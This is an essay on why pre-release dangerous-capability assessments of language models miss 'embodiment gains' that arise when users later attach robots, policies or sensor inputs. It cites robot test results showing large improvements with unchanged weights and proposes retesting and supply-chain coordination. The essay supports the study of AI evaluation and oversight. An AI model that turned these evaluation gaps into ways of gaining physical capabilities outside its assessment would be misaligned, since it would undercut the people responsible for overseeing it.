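AI companies assess a model's dangerous abilities before they release it, but somebody can connect the model to a robot long after the assessment is over. This weakens an assumption that an assessor might make, that a language model can't do physical harm without a person's help because it can only produce text. The assumption was already weak, since AI agents can hire people.

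Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe this problem more generally in *Position*. They use "non-model gain" for an improvement that doesn't come from the base model itself, such as one from better tools or more computing power at the time of use. They use "embodiment gain" for what a model becomes able to do when somebody connects it to sensors and machinery. They argue that such gains make assessment before release less reliable, because a developer can't foresee everything that people will attach to the model.

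Suppose a company assessed a language model in September 2026 and concluded that it could not handle objects. In November, Runway published Praxis-1. A user could have connected the language model to Praxis-1 the next day, and the model might then have been able to handle objects, even though its own weights had not changed. The company could not have tested this combination in September because the weights of Praxis-1 were not yet public.

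Goemans and colleagues treat embodiment as a problem for the future and offer no measurements of it. The robot tests from later in the year supply some. In each comparison, the weights of GPT-6 Astra stayed the same:

| What people added | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| One demonstration of a similar task (real robot) | 10 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Instructions for grasping with jointed hands (real robot) | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
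| Force readings as text (simulation) | 14% | 50% |
| π0.5, for a model that already had notes (simulation) | 29.7% | 54.2% |

The real-robot samples are very small, but all four results point the same way. An assessor who tested the model without these additions would have underestimated its performance by almost half or more.

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that progress in the base model may still matter most. Zhang's results support it. With the same controls, GPT-6 Astra succeeded about 25 times as often as GPT-5.5, whereas three of the four additions in the table multiplied its success rate by less than four. The fourth raised it from zero, but in only three attempts. Companies assess each new model, so they have a chance to catch such a jump. But a stronger model also makes better use of whatever people attach to it. Notes and π0.5 might have helped GPT-5.5 very little,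 and the assessor of a future model will have to allow for policies that do not exist yet.

Goemans and colleagues suggest developers ask what someone could get a model to do with a given amount of time and resources. Testing physical abilities would then mean giving the model the best robots and policies a user could obtain, and retesting when a much better policy appeared. They also say the companies along the supply chain would have to manage the risks of embodied models together. A company that rents out a policy can take part for as long as it runs the service. If it has published the weights, it can still warn the other companies but can no longer stop anyone from connecting its policy to a new model.
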